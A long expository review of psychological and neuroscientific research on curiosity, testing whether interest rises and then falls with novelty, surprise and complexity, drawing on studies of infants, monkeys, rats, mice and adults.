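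Researchers should also measure arousal, for instance by skin conductance, and compare readers whose arousal drops after a clue with readers whose arousal doesn't. If the clue works by lowering arousal, only the first group should become more interested in a difficult poem. A drop in arousal alone wouldn't show that the clue works this way, because readers may be calmer when they are less confused, whichever theory is right.

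Pictures with hidden faces might suit this test even better, because people make sense of them at a definite moment. In a 2013 experiment by Muth and Carbon, which the Glasgow bibliography also describes, 30 people saw 36 pictures, some with a hidden face and some without, for half a second each in 13 rounds. Repetition alone did not make people like a picture more, but they liked it more for a while just after they spotted a face. Both accounts can explain this, because seeing a face turns many blotches into one object and also makes sense of them. Recording skin conductance at that moment would show whether the change in liking comes with a drop in arousal.

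### Does one have to solve it?

"Making sense" of something can't always mean solving it. In 2015 Muth, Hesslinger and Carbon asked 39 people to rate 17 ambiguous modern artworks. According to the Glasgow bibliography, people were more interested in works they found more ambiguous and in works that gave them stronger insights, but their interest didn't depend significantly on how solvable the ambiguity seemed. With only 39 people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Silvia's theory can also accommodate the result if coping potential means expecting to understand something along the way, as people do with a Cubist portrait even when they never fully make out the face.

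A lack of confusion is also not enough to make people interested. In another 2015 study, by Fayn and colleagues, 225 students rated 18 paintings. Students drawn to art and sensory experience found the paintings less confusing (−0.31) and more interesting (0.61). Students drawn to abstract ideas found them less confusing by almost the same amount (−0.29), but no more interesting (−0.06). Perhaps the students drawn to ideas could follow the paintings well enough but didn't care about them.

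### Why most gaps leave people cold

The question of when Luxembourg introduced postcodes raises the same difficulty. It is unfamiliar and simple, so by Silvia's two judgements it should be fairly interesting. In 2011 Connelly proposed a third appraisal, goal relevance, which is how much something matters to a person's own concerns. It predicted interest in academic texts even after Connelly controlled for the other two.

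Audrin and Coppin tested these appraisals on 121 people, who read 44 short German sentences, half of them food metaphors such as "she gazed at him sweetly". The participants rated their interest and confusion from 1 to 7, and how complex, familiar, important and easy to understand the sentences were. Importance predicted interest most strongly, with a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.15 for ease of understanding and 0.08 for novelty. Complexity predicted confusion but not interest.

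The result for complexity matters because Silvia had combined novelty and complexity into one score, so the earlier studies can't show which one made the art interesting. But a sentence about a sweet gaze is hardly complex, and the sentences may have varied too little in complexity for it to have an effect. It also seems odd to measure relevance by asking how "important" such a sentence is, and some people may have rated how much they liked it instead.

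Erdemli and colleagues build relevance into a broader model of curiosity. They observe that people ignore nearly all the gaps in their knowledge. If noticing a gap were enough to make people curious, they remark, encyclopedias would be addictive. In their model, curiosity is the anticipation of a reward. People automatically appraise each gap they notice, and become curious mainly when they judge it highly relevant and feel able to cope with the answer. Once they have the answer, they compare how much they enjoyed it with how much they expected to, and this changes how curious they will be about the subject next time.

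The model predicts anxiety and avoidance when a gap is relevant but people feel unable to cope. Erdemli and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects their spouse of an affair. They may want to know the truth if they could leave or repair the marriage, but prefer not to find out if they can't afford a divorce. Unpleasant knowledge can therefore also arouse curiosity, as true-crime stories do, if people feel they can handle it.

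Silvia uses "coping" to mean being able to understand something, but in the example of the affair it means being able to live with the answer. The two often differ. A final demand from the bank is easy to understand but hard to face, while an algebra proof is hard to understand but easy to face. Low coping potential should produce anxiety in the first case and confusion in the second, so asking study participants only whether they can "cope" would mix up two different reasons for losing curiosity.

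As evidence for relevance, Erdemli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became more curious about an answer after making a guess. They suggest that guessing makes the answer personally relevant, because people want to know whether they were right, and that such results are hard to explain otherwise. But the information-gap theory can also explain them, since guessing draws attention to the question.

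They also say the model would be refuted if people were curious about something that had low relevance and that they felt unable to cope with. This is hard to test because the scheme they borrow for classifying appraisals counts novelty and pleasantness as parts of relevance, along with a person's goals and needs. A gap of low relevance would therefore have to be familiar, unpleasant and unconnected with anything the person wants, and few theories predict curiosity about that. The model would be easier to test if researchers measured personal relevance separately from novelty and pleasantness, and predicted in advance how much each would add to curiosity.

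## Does curiosity rise and fall within one person?

Much of the evidence for the peak that all four accounts assume consists of group averages, which can peak even if no individual's curiosity does. Suppose half of a group rate their curiosity about a simple, a moderately complex and a very complex picture as 1, 3 and 3, and the other half rate it as 3, 3 and 1. Nobody's ratings rise and then fall, but the averages do, at 2, 3 and 2.

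Averaging different people's ratings can create a false peak only if at least some people's ratings level off or bend. If half the people give ratings of 1, 2 and 3 and the other half give 3, 2 and 1, the average is a flat 2. Averaging can also shrink a real peak. If one person rates four pictures 1, 5, 1 and 1 and another rates them 1, 1, 5 and 1, each has a clear favourite, but their average ratings are 1, 3, 3 and 1.

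This matters because the accounts describe what happens within one person. If the peak exists only in the average across people, neither an aversion system nor anything else is needed to explain a fall in one person's curiosity.

### Parabolas, two lines and narrow ranges

Even with one person's ratings, the usual test for a peak is unreliable. Researchers fit a parabola,

$$y = a + bx + cx^2$$

and report an inverted U if $c$ is negative and statistically significant. But a negative $c$ only shows that the line bends downwards. Take someone whose curiosity about five pictures of increasing complexity is 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10. It never falls. The best-fitting parabola nevertheless peaks at about 9.9, between the fourth and fifth pictures, and has dropped to 9.6 by the fifth. With enough data of this kind, $c$ would be highly significant and the peak would still be imaginary.

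In 2018 the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn proposed a stricter test that instead fits two straight lines, one to the lower values of $x$ and one to the higher. For an inverted U, the first line must slope up, the second must slope down, and each slope must be significant by itself. In the example above, the line through the first three pictures rises by 4 points per picture and the line through the last three rises by 1, so there is no inverted U.

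The result depends on where the first line stops and the second starts. Simonsohn's method first fits a flexible curve to find the fairly flat region around the apparent peak. It then puts the break within that region so that the side with the weaker evidence gets more of the data, which gives the test a better chance of detecting a real fall. The test doesn't solve the averaging problem, though. Ratings of 2, 3 and 2 from the two groups above would pass it easily with enough people, so a researcher interested in individuals has to apply it to each person separately.

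As with Berlyne's simpler pictures, researchers can also miss a real fall if their stimuli don't cover enough of the range. In the worked example of the two-system account, the peak was at an intensity of 0.43. A researcher who used pictures between 0.1 and 0.4 would find that people always like more complexity, and one who used pictures between 0.5 and 0.9 would find that they always like less. This may have happened in *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes*. Older infants looked longer at photographs with more edges, but younger infants and toddlers did not. One explanation in the paper is that the photographs didn't vary over the right range for the younger infants, though these infants may also have been unable to see some of the edges.

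That explanation is reasonable, but it could fit almost any result. A steady rise can be the left half of an inverted U, a steady fall the right half, and a flat line the top. The curve makes a testable prediction only if researchers know where their stimuli lie on the horizontal axis before they look at the results.

### Toys in boxes

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, met this requirement by calculating how surprising each event should be. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months watched a patterned box on a screen. Every two seconds the box opened and closed, revealing either a toy or nothing. How often the toy appeared varied in even steps across sequences, from hardly ever to nearly always. Each sequence ended when the infant looked away for a full second, or after one minute.

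The calculation assumes an ideal observer who begins by thinking that a toy and an empty box are equally likely, and then keeps count. After $n$ openings, $k$ of them with a toy, the observer gives the toy a probability of

$$P(\text{toy})=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

The surprise of an event with probability $P$ is $-\log_2 P$ bits. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, its next appearance has a probability of 11/12 and a surprise of only 0.13 bits, while an empty box would have a surprise of 3.58 bits. If the toy has appeared four times out of ten, seeing it again has a surprise of 1.26 bits.

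Infants were least likely to look away from events with a probability of about 42 per cent (about 1.25 bits). They were more likely to look away from events that were much more predictable or much more surprising.

Timing alone could have produced this pattern. Strong expectations take time to form, so the most and least surprising events tend to come late in a sequence. Infants may also tend to keep watching at the start, whatever is in the box. Kidd and colleagues therefore used a Cox regression, which compares the chance of looking away at each event with the usual chance at that point in a sequence. The effect of surprise remained, but it was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Each additional unit of squared surprise, measured in standard deviations, multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05.

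A second experiment gave stronger results. Thirty infants watched three boxes, each with its own toy, and one toy popped up at a time. The multiplier was 1.31, and it rose to 1.43 when the ideal observer model also accounted for which toy tended to follow which.

These regressions test for a bend, so they have the weakness described above. In the first experiment, the procedure kept only squared surprise, and a formula with a squared term alone has to be symmetrical around the average. The regressions also treated an infant's many sequences as if they came from different infants, which can make a weak effect look more certain than it is. But Kidd and colleagues also fitted a curve that could take almost any shape, and it showed infants looking away more at both ends of the range, which is better evidence for a fall than the squared term.

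### One curve for each infant

The average could still have combined two kinds of infant, some who liked predictable events and some who liked surprises. Piantadosi, Kidd and Aslin checked this in *Rich analysis and rational models* (2014) by estimating a separate curve for each of 41 infants who had watched the three boxes. The method allowed each curve to be flat, rise, fall or bend either way. Most of the curves were clearly U-shaped, meaning that the infant looked away least when events were moderately surprising. Only two infants had a U with one side more than twice as high as the other.

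The near-symmetry is useful evidence because infants like the people in the averaging example, whose interest changes on one side and is flat on the other, should have had very lopsided curves. Piantadosi and colleagues also ran their analysis on simulated infants. Half of the test was whether it could recover two opposite types from a mixture, and it did so without misidentifying them as U-shaped infants.

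However, the 41 curves are not independent evidence. A restless infant provides few observations, so Piantadosi and colleagues estimated each infant's curve partly from the other infants' data, on the assumption that infants probably resemble one another. This is sensible, but it pulls unusual infants' curves towards the group's. They warn that the individual curves "cannot be estimated very reliably", and the margins of error are wide.

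Another reason for caution about the left side of the curve is that infants forget quickly, according to the analysis, which allowed for forgetting. An event $i$ places back in the sequence counts for only $(i+1)^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ was about 4 for a typical infant, so the latest event counts for about 0.06 and the one before it for about 0.01. Infants also seemed to start out expecting every toy to some degree, as if each had already appeared about 0.1 times.

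With these rounded values, an infant who saw the same toy endlessly would still give it a probability of only 48 per cent, or 1.07 bits. A different toy would carry 1.93 bits. The group's curve is lowest near 1 bit, so a typical infant would hardly ever have seen anything more predictable than that low point. The range widens if the starting belief is weaker, and the estimates allow values close to zero. Still, the evidence that predictable toys bore an individual infant depends quite heavily on what the analysis assumes about that infant's memory.

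### Older children and monkeys

*The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* extended the method to sounds, and *Visual Attention Preference for Intermediate Predictability in Young Children* (Cubit, Handsman and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 72 children aged three to six. The children watched unfamiliar objects pop out of four windows, without being told to look at them. They too were most likely to keep watching when the events were moderately surprising.

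The effect was small, and surprise plainly mattered less than whatever else made the four-year-olds look away from the screen. According to the fitted formula, a child was least likely to look away from an event about 0.6 standard deviations more surprising than average. Compared with that event, the chance of looking away was about 17 per cent higher for an event one standard deviation more predictable than average, and about 13 per cent higher for an event two standard deviations more surprising than average. A 10 per cent chance of looking away would therefore rise to only about 11 or 12 per cent.

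Cubit and colleagues found no clear difference between younger and older children, or between those with higher and lower scores on three tests of attention and mental speed. This is a little surprising, since older infants prefer much finer chequerboards than newborns do. Perhaps four windows are too few for age to matter. Cubit and colleagues analysed only groups, and suggest that estimating a curve for each child would require much more data per child.

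Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, showed five male rhesus monkeys 80 sequences of coloured shapes popping out of three boxes. The monkeys got a drop of water every time a shape appeared, wherever they were looking, so watching earned them no extra water. They were fastest to look at moderately surprising shapes and least likely to look away from them. All five showed a similar pattern, which makes this some of the better evidence about individuals, though five is a small sample.

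Some of the pattern came from other features of the sequences, such as repeated shapes and the distance between one shape and the next. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for these, the effect on looking away was much smaller (the squared term fell from 29.0 to 6.4) and only just significant. The U disappeared when they calculated surprise from which shape usually followed which, although this had been the better method in infants. They think the monkeys' earlier training may explain the difference from infants, because it had included many tasks in which how often items appeared overall mattered more than their order.

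A third measure was how often the monkeys looked at a box before anything came out of it. For boxes that hadn't opened yet, they did this less and less as an opening became less likely. The same monkeys watching the same screen therefore produced a U on two measures and a steady decline on the third.

All these experiments measure where the animal looks, and an animal may stare at something without wanting more of it. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026) let Japanese macaques choose between two buttons in a touchscreen game similar to hide-and-seek. Both buttons made a puppet appear, but they differed in how unpredictable its position was. The game offered no food or drink as a reward. One experiment compared moderate unpredictability with low, and another compared moderate with high. In both, the monkeys' choices shifted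 towards the moderate button when the difference was large enough for them to notice.

This design resembles the two-lines test because it checks the rise and the fall separately. A preference that grew with unpredictability and then levelled off could explain the first result but not the second. The monkeys' choices are also closer to curiosity than looking is, because they had to act to make the uncertain event happen.

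### Infants who don't show the curve

Other experiments with infants have not found a peak. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) showed infants of 8 to 11 months a ball being drawn from a container. None, half or all of the balls in the container were the same colour as the one drawn, which made the event impossible, moderately likely or certain. The event's likelihood didn't affect how long the infants looked at the whole scene, but it did affect how long they looked at particular parts of it, which shows that they noticed the difference.

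Infants also usually look less and less at a single picture as it is repeated, and look longer again when a new one replaces it. This steady decline is compatible with the peak for sequences, because there is nothing left to predict in a still picture after the first few seconds. But it means the peak doesn't apply to everything infants look at.

Surprise may be the wrong quantity to measure. In *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity in Early Childhood*, de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which a shape disappeared and then reappeared in one of four places on a screen. The experimenters calculated how surprising each appearance was and how much it should change an observer's expectations, which is called its information gain. Information gain predicted eight-month-olds' looking times better than surprise did.

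Surprise and information gain can differ considerably. Before the first appearance, each place has a probability of 25 per cent. If the shape appears in the top left corner, that corner's probability might rise to 40 per cent, while each of the others might fall to 20 per cent. The surprise is 2 bits and the information gain is about 0.08 bits. If the shape appears there ten times in a row and then somewhere else, the same method gives a surprise of 3.8 bits, almost twice as much. The gain is only about 0.03 bits, because after ten appearances in the same corner, one elsewhere changes the probabilities little.

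An infant who followed information gain would therefore often look away from very surprising events, and a researcher who had measured only surprise would see looking time fall. The learning account predicts this, and the toy-box experiments don't rule it out. De Boer and colleagues also found that infants differed in how closely their looking followed information gain, and that this difference was related to their IQ at three and a half. A single curve for all infants leaves out this variation, whatever is on its horizontal axis.

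### Interest and liking

When adults report what they feel, their answers depend on which feeling they are asked about. In 1967 Hy Day asked people to judge random polygons with different numbers of sides. As the shapes became more complicated, interest held up better than pleasingness. Someone can find a shape with dozens of jagged corners ugly and still want to look at it. In 2006 Samuel Turner and Paul Silvia similarly showed that people could be interested in disturbing paintings without finding them pleasant.

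A study that measures only how much people like something may therefore find a peak at a level of complexity where their interest is still rising.

Individuals may not show the peak in liking either. In *Liking versus Complexity* (2016), Yağmur Güçlütürk, Richard Jacobs and Rob van Lier asked 30 people to rate computer-generated grey images for complexity and liking. On average, liking followed an inverted U. The researchers then used a computer to group participants with similar ratings. One group liked the images less as they became more complex, and the other liked them more. The average peaked in the middle because it combined people with opposite tastes, much as in the example with ratings of 1, 3 and 3 and of 3, 3 and 1.

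Thirty people is a small sample, and sorting them by their ratings is bound to produce contrasts. Some participants in either group may have had a peak, and the two groups' peaks could also lie beyond opposite ends of the range of images. The two-system account allows this, since its curve need not have a peak. But because that account fits people who always want more, always want less or want a middling amount, it gives no reason to expect a peak in any particular person.

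The infant and adult studies both tested whether the inverted U found in group averages also appears within individuals, and they got opposite results. These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies measured different responses. An infant looks away from a box when something has just become too predictable or too odd, while an adult who rates an image is expressing a taste. Adults have had decades to develop different tastes in pictures, whereas the infants formed their expectations about a toy within a few minutes.

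### Music, and the appeal of the familiar

The largest count of studies favouring the curve comes from music research. In *Back to the Inverted-U for Music Preference* (2017), Anthony Chmiel and Emery Schubert reviewed 57 studies of how liking for music depends on its familiarity, complexity and similar properties. They judged 50 (88 per cent) compatible with an inverted U.

"Compatible" is a loose standard, because it includes studies that found only part of the curve. A study in which people liked a song more each time they heard it counts as compatible, since they may not have heard it often enough to tire of it, and so does a study in which they liked it less each time. Only a flat line, a dip in the middle or some more irregular pattern would clearly count against the curve. The review therefore shows that few results clearly contradict the curve, but the share of studies that found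 both a rise and a fall in the same listeners would be much stronger evidence.

The best-known contrary result is Robert Zajonc's "mere exposure" effect. In 1968 Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers' faces, some once or twice and some as many as 25 times. The more often people had seen an item, the more they liked it or the more favourable they guessed its meaning to be. If novelty attracts people up to a point, the items seen 25 times should instead have become dull.

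The usual defence is that these stimuli started out too unfamiliar, past the peak of the curve. Repetition first brings a strange character closer to the ideal level, and 25 brief showings may not be enough to push it past. Berlyne's 1970 experiments support this, since complex patterns gained appeal before losing it. So does a 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues, which combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to rise with exposure and then bend downwards. This conclusion relies partly on a squared term, so the evidence that the curve bends is stronger than the evidence that liking eventually falls.

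The defence works less well for Zajonc's faces. A stranger's photograph is not especially complex, and hardly anybody is overwhelmed by it. It seems more likely that people come to trust what has done them no harm, or that familiar things are easier to take in. Neither explanation has much to do with curiosity. People can grow fonder of a face each time they see it without wanting to find out more about it.

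### Which pairs of axes hold up

Ten and colleagues write that the link between knowledge and curiosity has "robust empirical support", citing studies of trivia, pictures and sequences. They define the curve very broadly, as any single-peaked relation between a measure of knowledge and a measure of curiosity. They note that researchers have measured knowledge by confidence, competence, complexity, surprise and exposure time, among other things. The support is much less consistent when each pair of measures is considered separately.

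| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Does it rise and fall within individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise of the next event in a simple sequence | Continuing to look | Probably, in infants and macaques; only group results for older children |
| Unpredictability of a puppet's position | Macaques' choice of button | Macaques preferred the middle to both extremes, in separate experiments |
| Confidence in a trivia answer | Wish to know the answer | For most people in small samples, but it depends on what they expect to need |
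| Complexity of an image | Liking | For some people at most; others' liking only rises or only falls |
| Complexity of an image | Interest | Interest rises for longer than liking, and there is little sign of a fall |
| Number of exposures | Liking | Often rises; a later fall depends on the stimulus and the number of exposures |

The first pair has the best support, because researchers calculated surprise in advance in several experiments and examined individuals in two. However, the effects are small, and looking is only a rough measure of curiosity. A peak in liking is well supported for groups but poorly supported for individuals.

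The relation that matters most to the two-system account, between curiosity and the combined strength of novelty, complexity and uncertainty, has the least direct evidence. In a good test, researchers would show each person a long series of items, from very dull to completely baffling, and ask after each one how much they wanted to know more. They would then fit two lines to each person's answers and count how many people had both a significant rise and a significant fall. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* describes how learners move on to more complicated material as they get used to what they see, so a person's peak may shift during the test. The researchers would therefore have to work quickly or use fresh material throughout.

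## Is the fall caused by aversion?

Even where curiosity falls at high intensities, an aversion system may not be the cause. The two-system account also awkwardly uses the discomfort of intense stimulation to explain two opposite behaviours. The discomfort that Berlyne called curiosity makes people approach and find out more, but in his later model discomfort makes them withdraw. Someone who finds a lump under their skin may spend the evening reading about lumps or avoid thinking about it for a month, and the account fits both.

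The usual reading of the curve is that people explore when their discomfort is mild and flee when it is severe. Alternatively, people may explore if they expect exploring to bring relief, however uncomfortable they are, and leave if they don't. This is close to the idea of coping potential in the appraisal account. *The Neural Markers of Perceptual Uncertainty/Curiosity* (2025) describes a similar proposal by Gruber and Ranganath, in which part of the frontal cortex evaluates a surprise, and the evaluation determines whether the person explores or holds back.

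To find out which explanation is right, researchers could give people equally baffling puzzles, tell only some of them that the answer is available, and let anyone leave. If only the strength of the discomfort matters, the promise of an answer should not affect whether people leave.

### Fear and novelty in rats

Some of the oldest evidence for an aversion system comes from a raised, Y-shaped maze that Montgomery built in 1955, with one walled arm and one open arm. *The elevated gradient of aversion* (Rico, Bonuti and Morato, 2019) reports that Montgomery's rats explored the open arm less. Montgomery concluded that novelty can arouse a drive to explore and a drive to escape at the same time. Similar mazes later became a standard way to study anxiety.

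But both arms were presumably new to the rats, so novelty alone can't explain why they preferred one of them. They may have disliked an exposed place with a drop on either side. Rico and colleagues' own results suggest this too. They put ten rats, one at a time, in a raised alley that began as a covered tunnel, continued between high walls and ended as an open ledge. The rats made all their visits to the ledge in the first three minutes of a two-hour session, although by then they were losing interest in the rest of the alley as well. If fear of novelty had kept them off the ledge, they should have ventured onto it more often as it became familiar.

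Drugs that change anxiety give mixed results. In Rico and colleagues' alley, rats explored more after a dose of chlordiazepoxide, which reduces anxiety. In an earlier maze that was half walled and half open, rats also avoided the open half, but none of five doses of the same drug made any difference.

Sheldon (1969), in *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, ran a better test by varying the amount of novelty. Each of 72 rats had lived for two weeks with either a ceramic figure or a metal locket in its cage. Once a day, Sheldon placed each rat on a runway leading to two boxes, one with the familiar object and one with a new object. On the first day, when the runway was strange, 52 of the 72 rats chose the familiar object. By the twelfth day they had got used to the runway, and 48 chose the new object. On the last day, half of the rats first spent an hour in a cage with a hamster,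 six strange rats and an assortment of new objects and smells. These rats tended to choose the familiar object again.

This is good evidence that too much novelty makes rats prefer what they know, and that the novelty of the surroundings counts towards the total, as Gustafsson and colleagues proposed. It is weaker evidence that fear is the reason. Sheldon also recorded defecation, a common sign of fear in rats, and found no link between it and the object a rat chose. Perhaps defecation is too crude a sign, but a rat that was overloaded rather than afraid might well have made the same choices.

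Later animal research supports the idea that attraction to new things and fear of them are separate. *Neophilia in wolves and dogs* (2025) describes them as independent motives, since an animal that isn't afraid of a strange object may still have no interest in it. According to *Seizing opportunities* (2025), a study of cockatoos, researchers measure fear by comparing how long an animal takes to start eating with and without a strange object beside its food. They measure attraction by removing the food and timing how long the animal explores the object.

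Even so, avoidance depends on more than fear. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* (2026) discusses an experiment in which wild rats showed no sign of avoiding new things. They may have been just as frightened as laboratory rats but keener on the food.

For the two-system account to hold, attraction and fear must be independent, and fear must keep growing with novelty after attraction has levelled off. Comparing a strange object with no object, or with a familiar one, can't show that the second condition is met.

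### Two systems in the brain

Berlyne based his reward and aversion systems partly on experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which researchers put electrodes into animals' brains. James Olds and his colleagues found places in the brain where rats would press a lever repeatedly to receive a small electric current. With electrodes in other places, animals worked to switch the current off, and in a few they switched it on and then off again. So reward and aversion seem to depend on partly different regions. But these experiments used electric current rather than new pictures or strange noises, so they don't show that novelty activates the reward regions first and the aversion regions later.

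In a more recent study of mice, *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) measured responses to novelty itself. They recorded signals from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward and learning, in two parts of a brain region called the striatum. In the ventral striatum, a new cue produced no response until the mice had learned that a reward followed it. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, new cues produced a strong response, which weakened over time depending on what the cue predicted.

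Dopamine in the tail seems to help mice keep their distance from new objects. According to *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025), dopamine rises there when a mouse retreats from a new object, and mice with larger rises explore the object less. *Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* cites evidence that destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the tail stops mice from avoiding new things. Its own experiment activated neurons that reduce dopamine in the tail whenever a mouse came near a new object. The mice retreated less, although the control group had only three animals.

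These results are some of the best evidence that a separate process makes animals back away from novelty. But they only partly fit Berlyne's model. In his model, the reward system responds to novelty first, whereas in Menegas and colleagues' mice, novelty strongly activated the tail of the striatum and did not activate the ventral striatum. The tail also responded to rewards and neutral stimuli, so it isn't simply an aversion system.

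Hungry mice explored a new object more, which the 2025 study attributes to weaker dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum. Sun and colleagues leave hunger out of their model of curiosity, and this effect makes the omission less harmless than it looks.

A mouse might also retreat because it expects danger rather than because the object is very novel. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (2025) models mice near a new object as weighing possible rewards against possible dangers. In this model, mice can behave differently because they have different expectations or tolerate different amounts of risk. A very strange object would repel a mouse only if it might be dangerous, so we couldn't assume that an elaborate but harmless pattern would repel a person.

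### More curious but less happy

If unpleasantness causes the fall, people should become less curious as uncertainty becomes more unpleasant. Van Lieshout, de Lange and Cools (2021), in *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness*, found the opposite. In each of 408 rounds, participants saw a vase of 20 red and blue marbles, divided 10 and 10, 15 and 5, or 18 and 2. Each colour stood for a sum between 10 and 90 cents, to be gained in half of the rounds and lost in the other half. The computer then drew a marble and added or subtracted the money. Participants could not affect the result, so knowing it had no practical use.

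One group of 34 people rated how happy they were that the lottery would be played, and another 34 rated how curious they were about the outcome, both from 0 to 10. Van Lieshout and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the possible outcomes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i (x_i-\mu)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of colour $i$ in cents, $p_i$ is its probability and $\mu$ is the average value. With ten marbles of each colour, the variance is 100 if the colours are worth 40 and 60 cents, and 1,600 if they are worth 10 and 90.

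| When uncertainty rises by one standard deviation | Estimated range of the change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Curiosity | Up by 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Happiness, all lotteries | Down by 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Happiness, losses only | Down by 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Happiness, gains only | Between down 0.04 and up 0.01 |

Curiosity increased with uncertainty for both gains and losses. Happiness decreased slightly, but the decrease was clear only for losses. *Curiosity or savouring*, an earlier set of lottery experiments by van Lieshout and others, also found that uncertainty increased curiosity about both gains and losses. In one of those experiments, people chose whether to see each outcome instead of rating their curiosity.

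So an unpleasant kind of uncertainty can make people more curious. This is a problem for any version of the two-system account that treats curiosity as pleasure minus anxiety. The finding fits Berlyne's older view that curiosity is itself a discomfort.

The evidence of unpleasantness is weak, though. The effect on happiness was roughly a fifteenth of the effect on curiosity, and the two ratings came from different people. The scale started at "not happy at all", so it couldn't distinguish dislike from indifference. The question was also about the lottery, and someone may dislike a gamble that could cost them 90 cents without minding the wait to find out.

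In half of the blocks, participants knew that they would never see the outcomes. This made no difference to their happiness or their curiosity. The unchanged happiness is odd if not knowing was what bothered them. Participants had no way to leave or to look for the answer, so the experiment couldn't show what makes people choose between exploring and withdrawing, and the prospect of relief may still matter to that choice. Van Lieshout and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy with the marbles and sums to think about whether they would see the outcome.

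Curiosity also never fell in these experiments. Van Lieshout and colleagues think it falls in trivia experiments because people tend to know least about subjects that don't interest them. This is plausible, but a lottery with two possible results is easy to understand however uncertain it is, so the experiments give little idea of what happens when people face something bewildering.

### A blurred picture and its relief

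Jepma, Verdonschot and colleagues (2012), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the induction and relief of perceptual curiosity*, looked for brain activity reflecting the discomfort of curiosity. While in a brain scanner, nineteen people viewed pairs of pictures of common objects. Some pairs began with a picture too blurred for most people to recognise. The second picture showed either the same object clearly or a different object, so it satisfied curiosity only half the time.

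Blurred pictures produced more activity than clear ones in the anterior cingulate cortex and the right anterior insula, two regions that respond to pain, errors and other unpleasant things. When a clear picture revealed what the blurred object was, activity increased in parts of the striatum associated with reward. In a surprise memory test, people recalled an average of 10.4 of the clear pictures that had revealed a blurred object, and 6.1 of those that had followed an unrelated blurred picture.

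The results fit Berlyne's idea that curiosity is unpleasant and information relieves it. People who said they were more disappointed when a blurred object was never identified had stronger responses in the cingulate. But Jepma and colleagues point out that these regions have many other functions, so activity there doesn't prove that anyone felt uncomfortable. They didn't ask people how unpleasant the blurred pictures were.

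Other brain studies weaken the discomfort interpretation. In *Induction and Relief of Curiosity Elicit Parietal and Frontal Activity* (2018), the insula responded when people received information, and responded more strongly when they learned more from it. If insula activity reflected the discomfort of not knowing, it should have dropped then. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* (2019) notes that most brain-imaging studies of curiosity find activity in the anterior cingulate, but proposes that this activity signals a conflict to resolve, which needn't be unpleasant.

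Kang and colleagues found that trivia questions produced more activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum that responds when people expect a reward, when they aroused more curiosity. This suggests that curiosity is pleasant. Jepma and colleagues reply that an answer followed every question, so people may have been enjoying the prospect of the answer rather than the wondering. Wondering could easily be unpleasant even when the prospect of an answer is pleasant, just as a hungry person can dislike being hungry but enjoy the smell of dinner.

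A more serious problem for the two-system account is that Jepma and colleagues used only moderately blurred pictures. Nicki found in 1970 that people are most uncertain and most curious at this level of blur. If the brain activity does reflect discomfort, people are uncomfortable when they are most curious. Aversion could explain the fall only if discomfort kept growing as the pictures became more blurred. It seems more likely to shrink, since a grey smudge doesn't look like anything in particular and is hardly distressing. Researchers could settle this by scanning people at every level of blur and asking them how they felt.

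### Interest and deprivation

Jordan Litman addresses whether curiosity is pleasant by dividing it into two kinds, interest and deprivation. In his tip-of-the-tongue study, interest corresponds to the enjoyment of new ideas and deprivation to the discomfort of not knowing. *Piquing Curiosity* (McNeely-White and Cleary, 2023) describes deprivation as the more intense kind, which drives people harder to find out. A person might feel interest while browsing in a bookshop and deprivation while trying to remember where they parked the car.

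This division removes some of the tension in Berlyne's account, because the pleasant and unpleasant kinds of curiosity no longer have to be points on one curve. But it doesn't explain why people withdraw. If deprivation makes people search harder, more deprivation should make them search even harder, so something else has to make them give up.

Questionnaires have not clearly tied specific curiosity, the unpleasant kind, to anxiety. Nishikawa, Kanai and colleagues (2026), in *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity*, report that Spielberger and Starr expected specific curiosity to be more closely linked to anxiety than diversive curiosity. But in a study with an older questionnaire, both kinds had the same correlation with an anxious temperament, −0.15. Anxious people were slightly less curious in both ways, but anxiety accounted for only about 2 per cent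 of the variation in curiosity. Similarly, anxious students in the classroom study asked as many questions as anyone else.

Nishikawa and colleagues translated a Japanese questionnaire into English and tested it on 687 students at the University of Sussex. The questionnaire measures diversive and specific curiosity without assuming that either feels good or bad. It is based on a theory by Hatano and Inagaki, who argue that specific curiosity doesn't have to be unpleasant, and that people who meet far too much information or too large an inconsistency avoid or ignore it.

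Those are different reactions, and only avoidance suggests aversion. The new questionnaire can't yet distinguish between them. The students took a short personality test that includes neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, but Nishikawa and colleagues used only its score for openness to experience.

### Not wanting to know

People also turn away from information because it may be bad news, as when someone leaves a letter from the hospital unopened. In one experiment, 140 people faced two random losses in each round. Both losses counted, but people could find out the exact size of only one, and looking changed neither. About half preferred to look at the loss they expected to be smaller, 17 per cent preferred the one they expected to be larger, and expected size made no clear difference to the rest. With gains instead of losses, 72 per cent of 257 people preferred to look at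 the one they expected to be larger. Many people also preferred to look at whichever amount was more uncertain, so both the wish for good news and the wish to reduce uncertainty affected their choices.

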